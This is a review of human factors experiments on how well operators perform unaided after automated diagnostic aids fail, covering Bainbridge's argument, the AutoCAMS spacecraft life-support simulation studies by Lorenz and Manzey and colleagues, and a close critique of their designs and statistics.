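# Return-to-manual performance after failures of automated decision aids

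## What return-to-manual experiments measure

Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task unaided after a period in which automation did part or all of it. Most experiments on it, which belong to human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), concern decision aids. These are automated systems that diagnose a situation, recommend actions or carry them out once a person approves. Examples include car navigation systems and the diagnostic software in a chemical plant's control room. If the plant's software fails, an operator who has spent months confirming its diagnoses has to find the fault alone. The practical question is how well and how quickly the operator can still do that.

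### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It mainly discusses process industries, where designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The designers leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

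Operators who take over from automation need skills they have not been using while it ran. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to turn a control and when, so after a long period of monitoring, an expert can perform much like a novice. Knowledge suffers too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They also come to understand how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching alone does not provide. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator ought to be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded" than usual.

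Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The evidence in her paper on smooth and oscillating control came from comparing experienced operators with inexperienced ones. She inferred that an expert who had fallen out of practice would resemble the novices. To test that inference, researchers have to follow the same people from manual work into automation and back to manual work.

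### How much the aid does

Aids differ in how much of the task they take over, and researchers call this the degree of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the usual framework. They divided the work that automation can do into four stages:

- information acquisition, which means collecting and filtering data
- information analysis, which means working out what the data show, as in a diagnosis
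- decision and action selection
- action implementation

Within each stage, automation can do a little or a lot, and researchers speak of lower and higher levels.

The degree of automation rises when an aid works at a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives alarms as an example. A master alarm indicates only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the particular critical situation supports the same stage, information analysis, at a higher level. A system that also recommends a response has a still higher degree of automation because it supports a later stage, action selection.

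This ranking does not show how far apart two aids are, and it cannot order a pair in which one aid does more at an early stage while the other reaches a later stage. It is still enough to test the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that gave identical diagnoses and differed in what came afterwards.

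| Condition | Diagnosis | Choice of actions | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Information analysis support | Aid | Operator | Operator |
| Action selection support | Aid | Aid | Operator |
| Action implementation support | Aid | Aid | Aid, once the operator confirms |

### One fault in AutoCAMS

Those aids were part of AutoCAMS, a laboratory simulation of a spacecraft life-support system in which operators diagnose and manage faults. According to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, the software came out of work for the European Space Agency on performance and mental stress in closed cabins, and a group at the Technische Universität Berlin later produced a simplified version.

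In the version Manzey and colleagues used, five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Each has a target range, which can be narrow. *Pattern Recognition of Momentary Mental Workload Based on Multi-Channel Electrophysiological Data* gives an oxygen range of 19.6% to 20.0% in a related version. Normally the software keeps everything in range and the operator only supervises. Nine malfunctions can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, including blocked, leaking or stuck-open valves and defective sensors.

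When an oxygen valve starts to leak, a master alarm comes on and a counter shows the seconds since the fault began. An operator without an aid has to find the cause from readings that are normally hidden. The operator can click on the tank, the flow meter or the history graph to see that one reading for ten seconds. Each malfunction has its own symptoms, so the operator compares the tank level, the flow through the valve and the recent course of the oxygen supply to work out which fault would produce that combination. Two to four readings are enough to identify most faults. For the most complex faults, the readings leave two possible causes, and the operator also has to intervene in the system and see how it reacts.

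The operator then picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator must control the oxygen subsystem by hand. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (Clegg, Wickens and colleagues) gives "Turn Oxygen flow to high" as an example of a step in this process. If the repair is correct, the alarm turns green and the software resumes control. If it is wrong, the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep the oxygen steady while looking for the real cause.

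The operator also records the carbon dioxide value every 60 seconds and clicks on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. These secondary tasks take up attention, and performance on them can show whether the operator has kept up fault management by neglecting other work.

With an aid, the same alarm comes with a diagnosis. The operator can still click through all the readings before accepting the diagnosis, which is called verification. Because verification uses much the same clicks and reasoning as unaided diagnosis, a careful operator may keep practising diagnosis while the aid is running. But if the aid also controls the oxygen, the operator doesn't get to practise controlling it by hand.

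### Speed of diagnosis and quality of control

AutoCAMS studies rely mainly on two measures. Fault identification time is the number of seconds from the alarm until the operator sends the correct repair order. Out-of-target error is the number of seconds that a critical variable, usually oxygen, stays outside its permitted range during a fault.

Some invented numbers for the leaking valve show how they differ. The alarm comes on at second 0 and the operator sends the correct repair order at second 45, so fault identification time is 45 seconds. The repair ends at second 105. Oxygen drops below its range at second 30. The operator raises the flow and brings oxygen back into range at second 70, but overshoots, and the level stays above the range for another 10 seconds. Out-of-target error is 40 + 10 = 50 seconds.

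An operator who sends the same order at second 45 but neglects the flow diagnoses the fault just as fast but controls the system worse, because oxygen is out of range from second 30 until the repair ends 75 seconds later. Another operator might first order a repair for a blocked valve and send the right order only at second 120. The fault identification time is then 120 seconds, however quick the first guess was. Manzey and colleagues therefore also measured the percentage of faults for which the first repair order was correct.

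The two main measures, fault identification time and out-of-target error, are not independent. A slow diagnosis prolongs the fault and gives oxygen more time to drift, so out-of-target error can rise even when the operator's manual control is good. Skilled control can also keep oxygen in range during a long search, so a late diagnosis may not show up in the out-of-target score. Researchers therefore need to check the identification time before attributing a poor out-of-target score to poor control skill.

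Clegg and colleagues divided the sequence into smaller stages. They measured monitoring by how often people inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels before a fault, and detection by the time from the alarm to the first diagnostic action. They measured diagnosis by the proportion of repair orders that were correct and the number of checks made before ordering a repair, and fault management by time out of range.

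### Blocks and isolated failures

Experimenters take the aid away in two main ways. In one, participants work manually, then with the aid, then manually again. Manzey and colleagues used five blocks of 40 minutes, each with the same mix of six faults. Everyone worked manually in the first block. Three groups then had an aid for three blocks and lost it in the fifth, while a fourth group worked manually throughout. Because the researchers matched the faults for type and complexity, harder faults cannot explain poor performance in the final block.

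This design yields several faults before and after the aided period, and the first block gives each person a baseline. But people may handle the first fault poorly after losing the aid and recover by the third, so the average over six faults would show little or no decline. In a real plant, the first fault might be the only one that matters. The aided period is also short. Three blocks take two hours, while Bainbridge was worried about people who spend their careers supervising machines.

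The alternative is to scatter isolated failures among trials in which the automation works. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues did this in an air traffic control simulation for *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025). Over three half-hour scenarios, 30 pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The automation responded correctly to 24 of these conflicts and failed on the other six, which participants had to find and resolve themselves. The researchers measured whether participants dealt with each missed conflict (return-to-manual accuracy) and how quickly they did so (return-to-manual response time).

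Isolated failures resemble failures at work more closely, since they interrupt people who are supervising the automation. But each participant experiences only a few of them, and the early ones can change how that person behaves later. Someone who has just seen the automation fail has a reason to watch it more closely, so participants may be warier by the fifth failure in a session than they were at the first.

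### When the aid disappears, misses something or is wrong

"Automation failure" covers several events that leave people with quite different work to do.

If the aid disappears, the person can see that it is gone. In the last block of the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, for example, the alarm still comes on but without a diagnosis. Performance then depends largely on how well the person can diagnose and control the system.

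When an aid misses an event, the person gets no warning and has to notice the problem before using any manual skill. Failing to act because the aid gave no warning is an omission error. The six conflicts in the air traffic task were events that the aid missed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also studied an aid that missed faults. They found that experiencing misses during training reduced omission errors but not errors in response to wrong diagnoses.

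Wrong advice poses a different problem, because the person must first reject the answer the aid has given. Following an aid's wrong recommendation is a commission error. People who make one have not yet returned to manual work; in AutoCAMS, they do so when the wrong repair ends and the alarm is still red. The commission error rate therefore mainly measures how people use the aid. Treating it as a measure of manual ability would group people who could not diagnose the fault with people who never seriously tried.

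Clegg and colleagues put two of these events into one session. The aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, and in the next block it was unavailable. The order matters when comparing the results, because participants had already experienced one failure when the aid became unavailable.

### Why a control group matters

People who are new to a task improve with practice. In a block experiment, this improvement can hide the harm automation does to performance, so researchers need a group that works manually throughout to detect that harm.

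In an invented example, two groups each average 300 seconds of out-of-target error in the first manual block. One group then uses an aid for several blocks while the other continues by hand. Their scores in the final manual block are as follows.

| Group (invented numbers) | First manual block | Final manual block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided in between | 300 s | 290 s | −10 s |
| Manual throughout | 300 s | 230 s | −70 s |

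The aided group lost no skill, because it finished slightly better than it began, but it missed 60 seconds of improvement that the other group got from practice. A researcher who looked only at the aided group might wrongly report that the aid did no harm, and one who looked only at the final block might wrongly report that it had eroded people's skill. There would be a case for actual loss if the aided group's error had risen from 300 to 340 seconds.

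A gap like this can also arise by chance, especially in small groups. Researchers therefore test whether the change over time differs between the groups by more than chance would explain (an interaction between group and block).

The difference between losing a skill and never gaining it also matters outside the laboratory. Bainbridge observed that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and that the systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations, who start work with the automation already in place, may never acquire those skills. The engineering students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues were closer to this later generation, since they had no previous experience of the task and had trained on it only the day before. A failure to improve in such a group is weak evidence about what happens to veteran operators.

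### Four causes of a poor return

Someone may do badly after an aid fails for any of four reasons. They may have lost the skill or never learned it. The other two reasons relate to the moment of failure and can affect people whose skills are intact.

One possible cause is poor situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing the current state of a system, what it means and what will happen next, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator whose aid fails without warning doesn't have that time. If poor awareness is the cause, performance should be worst just after the failure and improve as the operator catches up, whereas the effects of a lost skill should persist until practice restores it. Researchers can also test awareness directly.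 In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings they had checked and how those readings related to one another.

Performance scores alone often don't show why people perform poorly after automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people work on a dynamic control task in which the automation failed several times. People recovered less well when the automation had been carrying out actions for them. Either lack of practice or losing track of the system could explain that result.

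The remaining cause is slow detection of the failure. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that making operators keep a log does not reliably solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later studies and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not fix it.

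How much slow detection affects a score depends on the simulation. Clegg and colleagues used a conspicuous master alarm so that no participant would miss the start of a fault, although the alarm did not indicate whether the aid's diagnosis was right. In the air traffic task of Griffiths and colleagues, an alert sounded for a missed conflict only once the two aircraft were too close, so response times include the time people took to notice the conflict as well as to resolve it.

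## Fault management in a simulated spacecraft: the 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues

Astronauts on long missions far from Earth will have to take more responsibility for onboard faults, and they will need software to help. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, studied what happens when that software fails and whether it matters how much it had automated. To their surprise, losing a moderately automated aid slowed people down more than losing a highly automated one.

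### Three aids and a complete failure

The task was an earlier version of AutoCAMS. Manzey and colleagues, who revised the software for their own experiments, describe the two tasks as essentially the same. The aid represented a model-based reasoning system, which is software that diagnoses faults by comparing how equipment behaves with a model of how it should behave.

The aid had three levels. At the low level, it gave operators a computerized fault-finding guide. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and advised on the recovery, which is action selection support. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto, which is a kind of action implementation support.

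The support failed completely in ten percent of the trials. Operators then had no wrong diagnosis to reject, but these trials provide little data, since an operator who handled thirty faults would lose the aid on only three.

### Fault identification slowed more at the medium level

While the aids worked, operators diagnosed faults more accurately, identified them faster and reported less workload. When the aids failed, operators took longer to identify faults, and the slowdown was greater at the medium level of automation than at the high level.

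The usual reasoning, however, favoured a medium degree of automation. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, this keeps the person involved in the task, so it should bring many of the benefits of automation while protecting against "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", the loss of situation awareness and manual skill that makes it hard to take over. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2001), in *The effects of level of automation on the out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity*, had already approached fault management in simulated spaceflight as a case of this problem.

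Some evidence also supported the usual view. In a planning task that Endsley and Kiris studied in 1995, people took longer to make decisions once they were working alone again. The largest loss was in a group whose aid resembled action implementation support. The expectation has persisted since the 2002 result, and Griffiths and colleagues restated the lumberjack effect in 2025.

Manzey and colleagues describe the 2002 experiment in two ways that don't agree, so readers who rely on their account could misunderstand what it found. In their introduction, they write that the high aid led to better return-to-manual performance, which matches what Lorenz and colleagues reported. In their discussion, they liken the result to their own, in which the most automated aid caused difficulties, and conclude that medium levels are better when people need to maintain manual skills. The two descriptions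 could both be right if the 2002 experiment had also found the opposite pattern for manual control of the system, which is the subject of the passage in the discussion, but Manzey and colleagues don't mention such a finding.

The result concerns finding the fault, not keeping oxygen in range during the repair, which users of the high aid had left to the aid. It also compares the high aid only with the medium one, so it does not show how either compares with the fault-finding guide, whose users had taken part in the diagnosis throughout. The result therefore does not show that more automation is safer in general.

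### Spare capacity for examining the fault

Lorenz and colleagues explained the result with data on information sampling, meaning the system readings people looked at while dealing with a fault. When the high aid was working, its users did not have to carry out the recovery, and the data indicated that this left them free to examine the fault. Manzey and colleagues summarize the difference as high-aid users spending more time cross-checking the proposed diagnoses. Users of the medium aid also had a diagnosis to check, but they had to work through a list of recovery steps too.

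When support failed, no aid carried out the recovery, so users of the high aid lost their spare capacity. Any advantage they had must have come from earlier trials, most likely from the practice in diagnosis that people get by checking an aid. Users of the high aid had done more checking and were probably in the habit of going straight to the readings when something went wrong, while users of the medium aid had been rehearsing recovery. Users of the high aid may therefore have had some accidental training in diagnosis, the skill they needed when the aid failed.

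Lorenz and colleagues describe this in terms of situation awareness and understanding of the fault. Those probably matter too, since an operator who has been following the readings knows more about the state of the system when the next fault begins. But understanding one fault helps little with a different one unless the operator learns something general from it, such as which readings distinguish a leak from a blockage.

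The sampling data are reasonable evidence that the high aid's users looked at more, or for longer, but weaker evidence about what they took in. Manzey and colleagues later found that some participants opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Comparing people who used the same aid would be a more convincing test of whether checking protects users when the aid fails. If it does, those who checked most while the high aid worked should have slowed down least when it failed. A difference between the two aids can't establish this, because the aids differed in other ways that could have affected both checking and recovery.

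### The veto interval

Manzey and colleagues base their main objection on one such difference. The high aid gave operators a fixed interval to veto its plan and went ahead if they didn't. With the medium aid, the recovery did not proceed until the operator acted. The two conditions therefore differed in time pressure and in what operators gave up by checking a diagnosis.

Suppose both aids show a diagnosis 5 seconds after the fault begins, a thorough check takes 20 seconds, and the high-automation aid acts at 35 seconds unless the operator stops it.

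| Aid (invented numbers) | Recovery starts if the operator accepts at once | Recovery starts after a thorough check | Delay from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | second 5 | second 25 | 20 s |
| High, with veto interval | second 35 | second 35 | none |

Every second of checking prolongs the fault with the medium aid, so a conscientious operator might reasonably hurry. Users of the high aid can check without prolonging the fault, and they can do little else about it until the interval ends. They might have checked more for that reason alone, even if carrying out the recovery themselves would have taken hardly any effort.

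Manzey and colleagues left out the fixed veto interval when they built their own highly automated aid. It acted as soon as the operator confirmed the diagnosis, so people could save time by agreeing quickly. They spent less time checking than people whose aid gave only a diagnosis. This weakens the spare-capacity explanation, because the aid still did all the recovery work, but its users worked faster instead of checking more. The comparison is between two separate experiments, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the veto interval was a large part of the reason for the extra checking in 2002.

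The interval might also have affected the scores more directly. If the aid sends the repair order at a fixed time, a quick operator cannot shorten the fault identification time by agreeing early. Manzey and colleagues, who found that the degree of automation affected identification time, suggest this is why Lorenz and colleagues found no such effect. The interval could also affect the results of the failure trials, because deterioration is the difference between identification times with and without the aid. For example, users of both aids might need 70 seconds to find a fault alone. If the medium aid's users average 30 seconds with support, they become 40 seconds slower when it fails. If the veto interval keeps the high aid's users at an average of 45 seconds with support, they become only 25 seconds slower, even though they are no better at finding faults alone.

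This is probably not the full explanation. Identification times with the working aids did not reliably differ between levels, which leaves less room for such a distortion. Manzey and colleagues also say that users of the high aid performed better after the failure, which is a stronger claim than that their performance changed less.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the medium aid a fixed interval too, so that operators could see the diagnosis but could not start the recovery for, say, 30 seconds. If those operators matched users of the high aid in how much they checked and how well they recovered when support failed, the interval would be enough to explain the 2002 result. If they still did worse, being spared the recovery work would seem to matter independently of the interval.

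Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the threat a highly automated aid poses to situation awareness need not lead designers to choose a lower level of automation, because automating the recovery can free people to understand the fault. If the interval was responsible instead, designers could get the same benefit by adding a pause and leaving the recovery to the operator, who would then stay in practice at it. However, the pause would delay every repair, including the great majority for which the diagnosis is right.

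### Practice during the experiment

Manzey and colleagues also object that practice effects were strong. Because people were still improving, losing the aid late in a session will look less harmful than losing it early. With failures in only one trial in ten, such differences have few chances to average out.

How serious this problem is depends on when the failures occurred. If they occurred at the same points in people's learning at every level of automation, general improvement would help everyone about equally and could not alone favor the high aid, though it would still make the size of the difference hard to estimate. If people had more experience when the high aid failed than when the medium one did, practice could account for the whole result.

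Practice may itself be part of the explanation that Manzey and colleagues are questioning. If users of the high aid learned more about diagnosis because they checked more, they would improve faster than users of the medium aid, and statistically removing all improvement over the session would remove some of the aid's real effect. It would be better to train people until their unaided times level off before introducing any aid. Later differences would then be easier to attribute to the aid, although the experiment would test how well people keep a skill and would show less about people who are still acquiring one.

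### Access to the raw readings

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that automating the recovery can help people understand faults, as long as the interface lets them sample information efficiently. Operators who can't get at the readings gain little from the time that automation frees up.

In a companion study, *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman (2002) again used a simulated spaceflight task. They found that integrating the display improved both how people gathered information and the decisions they made. Display integration generally means bringing together readings that people have to consider jointly. This could help in the version of AutoCAMS that Manzey and colleagues used, where readings soon disappear and an operator comparing a tank level with a flow rate may have to remember one while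 looking at the other.

An integrated display and a veto interval both make checking easier. The interval gives people time to check when they could not have sped up the repair anyway. The display reduces the time and memory that a check requires, so it should be particularly useful with an aid that waits for the operator, where slow checking prolongs the fault. This fits a later observation by Manzey and colleagues that people skipped more of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took more work to verify.

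Return-to-manual performance depends heavily on whether the integrated display still works after the aid fails. If the display is part of the ordinary controls, operators can keep using it to find faults themselves, and they will have practiced with it through the checks they made while the aid was working. If designers build it into the aid, it may disappear along with the diagnosis. Operators would then have to work out the fault from separate readings, which they had little reason to combine while the aid was working.

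## Manual performance before and after using three kinds of diagnostic aid

In the first of their two 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues measured unaided performance over a whole block of faults before and after people used an aid, instead of relying on occasional failures of the aid as Lorenz and colleagues had done. After using any of the three aids, people diagnosed faults about as accurately as before, and faster. Those whose aid had also carried out the recovery were slightly worse at keeping oxygen in range than at the start, while users of the other aids had improved. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak.

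### Training and random assignment

The participants were 56 engineering students aged 20 to 31. Each attended two 4.5-hour sessions. In the first, they learned how the subsystems worked and practiced identifying and managing every fault that could occur. They then all passed a questionnaire testing their knowledge of the procedures.

On the second day the researchers randomly assigned 14 students to each of four groups. One group worked manually throughout. The others had information analysis support (a diagnosis), action selection support (a diagnosis and a list of actions) or action implementation support (which also carried out the actions). Students in the aided groups practiced with their aid for several trials. Its diagnoses were always correct in these trials, but the researchers told students it was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a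 repair. The manual group did the same practice trials without an aid.

The five 40-minute blocks followed. In blocks 2 to 4, the aids correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults, six per block. Block 4 ended with a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed.

### Performance while the aids worked

In block 1, when nobody had an aid, the first repair order was correct for 81% to 87% of faults, depending on the group. Over the next three blocks, accuracy rose to about 100% with an aid, while the manual group averaged 91%. People were therefore already good at this task without an aid, and the aids removed most of the remaining errors.

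The aids differed more in speed and control.

| Aid | Correct first repair orders, block 1 (no aid yet) | Fault identification time, blocks 2–4 | Out-of-target error, blocks 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information analysis support | 86% | 28.3 s | 142.5 s |
| Action selection support | 81% | 28.5 s | 137.6 s |
| Action implementation support | 86% | 20.9 s | 103.1 s |

The out-of-target figures look like totals for a block of six faults, because a fault that takes 21 seconds to identify and 60 seconds to repair can't keep oxygen out of range for 103 seconds. If they are totals, oxygen was out of range for about 17 seconds per fault with action implementation support and for 23 or 24 seconds with the other aids. Its advantage over information analysis support was statistically significant, and its advantage over action selection support just missed significance (p < .07). This result isn't surprising,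 since action implementation support was the only aid that controlled the oxygen itself.

The advantage of action implementation support in identification time is harder to explain, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people with this support accepted the diagnosis sooner. Almost every first repair order was correct in these blocks, so identification time was practically the same as the time people spent before acting on the aid's diagnosis. Most of the seven seconds saved therefore counts both as a benefit of automation and as reduced checking.

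They may not all reflect less care, though. The three groups opened similar proportions of the readings that could help confirm a diagnosis. Also, users of the two less automated aids had to send the repair order themselves, while users of action implementation support only had to confirm the plan, which probably saved them some time.

The most automated aid, action implementation support, also left people with more capacity for other work. Its users became better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time (within five seconds of the full minute) as soon as they got the aid, while users of the other aids improved more gradually and the manual group hardly changed. The researchers suggested that the less automated aids demanded more of memory. Operators given only a diagnosis had to recall which actions to take, and those given a list of actions still had to remember how to perform them.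 Reaction times to the "communication link" icon did not differ reliably between groups. Reported workload fell in every group during blocks 2 to 4, most of all with action implementation support.

### Diagnosis after losing the aid

To measure return-to-manual performance, Manzey and colleagues compared the aided groups' scores in block 5 with their scores in block 1. The proportion of correct first repair orders did not change significantly, and the change did not differ significantly between groups. Fault identification time decreased, F(1, 39) = 6.24, p < .02, which the researchers attributed to practice.

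The accuracy result is weak evidence on its own. Participants faced six faults per block and on average got about one wrong in block 1, so they had little room to improve. With 14 people in a group, a modest decline could also have gone undetected. The improvement in speed is more informative, because people who had forgotten how to tell the faults apart would probably have taken longer to send the correct repair order.

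The likely reason is that participants kept diagnosing while they had the aid. They had been warned to check it, and on average they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. This figure stayed stable from block 2 to block 4, while they looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. The researchers saw this as people learning to check efficiently, and it may have helped them to find faults faster in block 5. People who accept an aid's diagnoses without checking would not get this practice, so the result may not carry over to workplaces where people have stopped checking.

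Participants completed a smaller share of the necessary checking steps as faults became more complex. The share was 97.6% for the simplest faults, which required two readings, 93.1% for faults requiring three or four readings, and 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required two interventions in the system. On these most complex faults, users of action implementation support completed significantly fewer steps than the other groups. Most of them opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions. They may therefore have become somewhat worse at diagnosing these faults, and a block average that included easier faults could easily have hidden the decline.

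### Control of the oxygen supply after losing the aid

Out-of-target error fell considerably from block 1 to block 5 in the groups that had used information analysis or action selection support, but rose slightly in the group that had used action implementation support.

The problem seems to have been in how operators handled the oxygen controls during a fault. Slow diagnosis is an unlikely explanation, because identification times had improved, and the size of the improvement did not differ significantly between the aided groups.

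The groups had also had very different amounts of practice at manual control. Users of the two less automated aids had to keep the oxygen steady by hand during each 60-second repair, which adds up to 18 minutes over the 18 correctly diagnosed faults in blocks 2 to 4. Users of action implementation support got no such practice, because the aid did this for them. The result fits Bainbridge's argument that control skills need regular use.

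The most automated aid thus gave the best control while it worked and the worst change in manual control after it stopped, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Studies of other tasks had similar results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* had linked poor recovery to automation that carries out actions, and Griffiths and colleagues found that air traffic control participants resolved missed conflicts faster after using the less automated of two aids.

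Studies of pilots suggest that automation weakens different skills. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that automation left pilots' manual motor skills largely intact but weakened situation awareness, failure diagnosis and deciding what to do next. This is compatible with the AutoCAMS result if people keep the skills they have practiced thoroughly or continue to use. Pilots have usually flown by hand for many hours before they rely on automation, whereas the students had learned to control the oxygen supply only the day before. The students also had a reason to keep diagnosing, because the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis. The AutoCAMS result therefore doesn't show that thinking skills generally survive automation and manual skills don't.

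### The strength of the statistical evidence

Manzey and colleagues described "some, albeit weak, indications" that the degree of automation affected return-to-manual performance. They did not report a significant difference in out-of-target error among the three aid groups. When they combined the users of information analysis and action selection support and compared them with the users of action implementation support, the change from block 1 to block 5 differed significantly between the two groups, F(1, 38) = 4.46, p < .05.

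Combining the groups was sensible, since neither of the less automated aids helped to control the system. But the researchers' stated prediction was that return-to-manual difficulties would increase with the degree of automation. They had not singled out action implementation support in advance. If users of action selection support had also done badly, the researchers could just as naturally have grouped the aids by whether they recommended actions. A p-value just under .05 is less convincing when researchers can choose between reasonable groupings after seeing the results than when they fix the comparison beforehand. They also tested three measures of return-to-manual performance, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

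The size of the effect is very uncertain too. The F of 4.46 means the observed difference was about 2.1 times its standard error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% of that difference to almost twice it. The true loss of manual performance from using the most automated aid could be close to zero or much larger than the loss in this sample.

The number of people included in the analysis is also unclear. In this kind of comparison, the second number in the parentheses equals the number of participants minus the number of groups, so F(1, 38) with two groups implies 40 people. But the researchers lost some out-of-target data to technical problems, and they state that they could use data from 13 of the 14 participants with information analysis support and 11 of the 14 with action selection support. Adding the 14 users of action implementation support gives 38 people, so the expected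 result would be F(1, 36).

The comparison of the three aids during blocks 2 to 4 has the same mismatch, since F(2, 37) again implies 40 participants. But the analysis of all four groups over all five blocks gives F(3, 48), which implies 52 participants and matches the total of 38 in the aided groups and 14 in the manual group.

These numbers would be consistent if two of the four excluded people had missing data only from the aided blocks and the other two only from the first or last block. Each of the smaller analyses would then have excluded two people, and the full analysis all four. The paper does not give this explanation, and the mismatch could be an error. The mismatch hardly affects the significance of the result, because an F of 4.46 gives a p-value of about .04 with either 38 or 40 people. The missing data matter more for action selection support, where the conclusion that users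 kept improving is based on as few as 11 people.

### Lost skill or missed practice

Manzey and colleagues describe the result both as a loss of skill and as an adverse effect on skill development. The second description fits the data better, because users of the less automated aids improved a good deal, while the scores of those who used action implementation support became only slightly worse. The researchers reported no separate test of whether that decline was more than chance.

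The participants' background also makes a large loss unlikely. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner previously had. The students had had theirs for only a day and were still learning to control the oxygen supply when the aid took over the task, so they missed two hours of learning that their fellow students got.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used a similar sequence and also found a difference in how much people improved. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI system for help, then alone again. Those who never asked for help improved substantially between the two solo phases. In the last phase they solved 3.86 items correctly per minute, against 3.42 for those who had asked. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who asked may have been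 weaker or less motivated to begin with. Random assignment in the AutoCAMS experiment makes such an initial difference less likely, though with 14 people in each group it could still arise by chance.

The researchers left the manual group out of their comparison of blocks 1 and 5, although it would have been the best baseline for measuring the effect of missed practice. They wrote that users of the less automated aids improved about as much as the manual group, and that users of action implementation support did not show a comparable improvement, but they reported no direct test of either claim. Their analysis of all four groups found that scores changed differently across the groups over the five blocks, but this can't confirm either claim because the analysis includes the large differences that appeared while the aids were working.

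A poor score in block 5 may not reflect skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that before-and-after comparisons can show a decline without separating lost skill from changes in effort, in the mix of cases or in general trends over time. The AutoCAMS design addresses the mix of cases by matching faults, and general trends by using randomly assigned groups, which should have shared any general effect of learning or tiredness.

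Effort and strain remain possible causes. Workload ratings rose in block 5 for everyone who had lost an aid, and most for users of action implementation support, whose work had suddenly increased the most. That abrupt change may have caused some of their difficulty. Scores for each of the six faults in block 5 would show whether they soon caught up, but the researchers reported only averages for the block.

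The researchers acknowledged that such effects usually take months or years to develop outside the laboratory, and that their experiment might underestimate them. This is plausible for operators who never control a system by hand.

### Action advice without a measurable cost

Users of action selection support improved at manual control, even though the aid had given them a complete list of what to do. They might have been expected to forget how to choose actions themselves, since the aid had chosen for them.

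The main reason is probably that out-of-target error measures how well people carry out actions. An operator told to turn the oxygen flow to high still has to find the control, watch how the level responds and turn the flow down before the level overshoots. Users of this aid carried out such actions themselves for every fault, as did people who had only a diagnosis.

The students could also have learned from the advice. They had already studied the procedures, and for three blocks they saw the right list of steps beside each diagnosis and then carried it out. This is similar to studying a worked example and may have strengthened their memory of what each fault required. In AutoCAMS, each fault had an appropriate set of steps that people could memorize. The advice might do more harm in a task where choosing the action is itself difficult, for instance because it requires weighing several risks.

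Manzey and colleagues concluded that a medium degree of automation, such as action selection support, which adds a list of recommended actions to the diagnosis, could be a good compromise between benefits and costs. Their results support keeping the operator involved in carrying out the actions when people may have to take the task back, but offer little reason to prefer action selection support to a diagnosis alone. Identification times were almost the same with the two aids, and out-of-target error differed by only five seconds per block.

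### The wrong diagnosis in block 4

The seventh fault in block 4 tested whether participants would notice that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. By then, they had seen the aid give 18 correct diagnoses in a row, in addition to those during training. They could open all the readings, which unambiguously contradicted this diagnosis.

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not unusually hard. At the manual group's error rate, only about three of the aided participants would have been wrong. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p of about .02).

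The researchers had expected more of these commission errors with more automation. Of the 14 people in each group, six made one with information analysis support, seven with action selection support and five with action implementation support. These differences were not significant. The groups were too small to show that the degree of automation makes no difference, but these results don't suggest that leaving more of the work to the operator protects against wrong advice.

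Skipping the checks explains only some of the errors. Seven of the 18 people had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had and still ordered the wrong repair.

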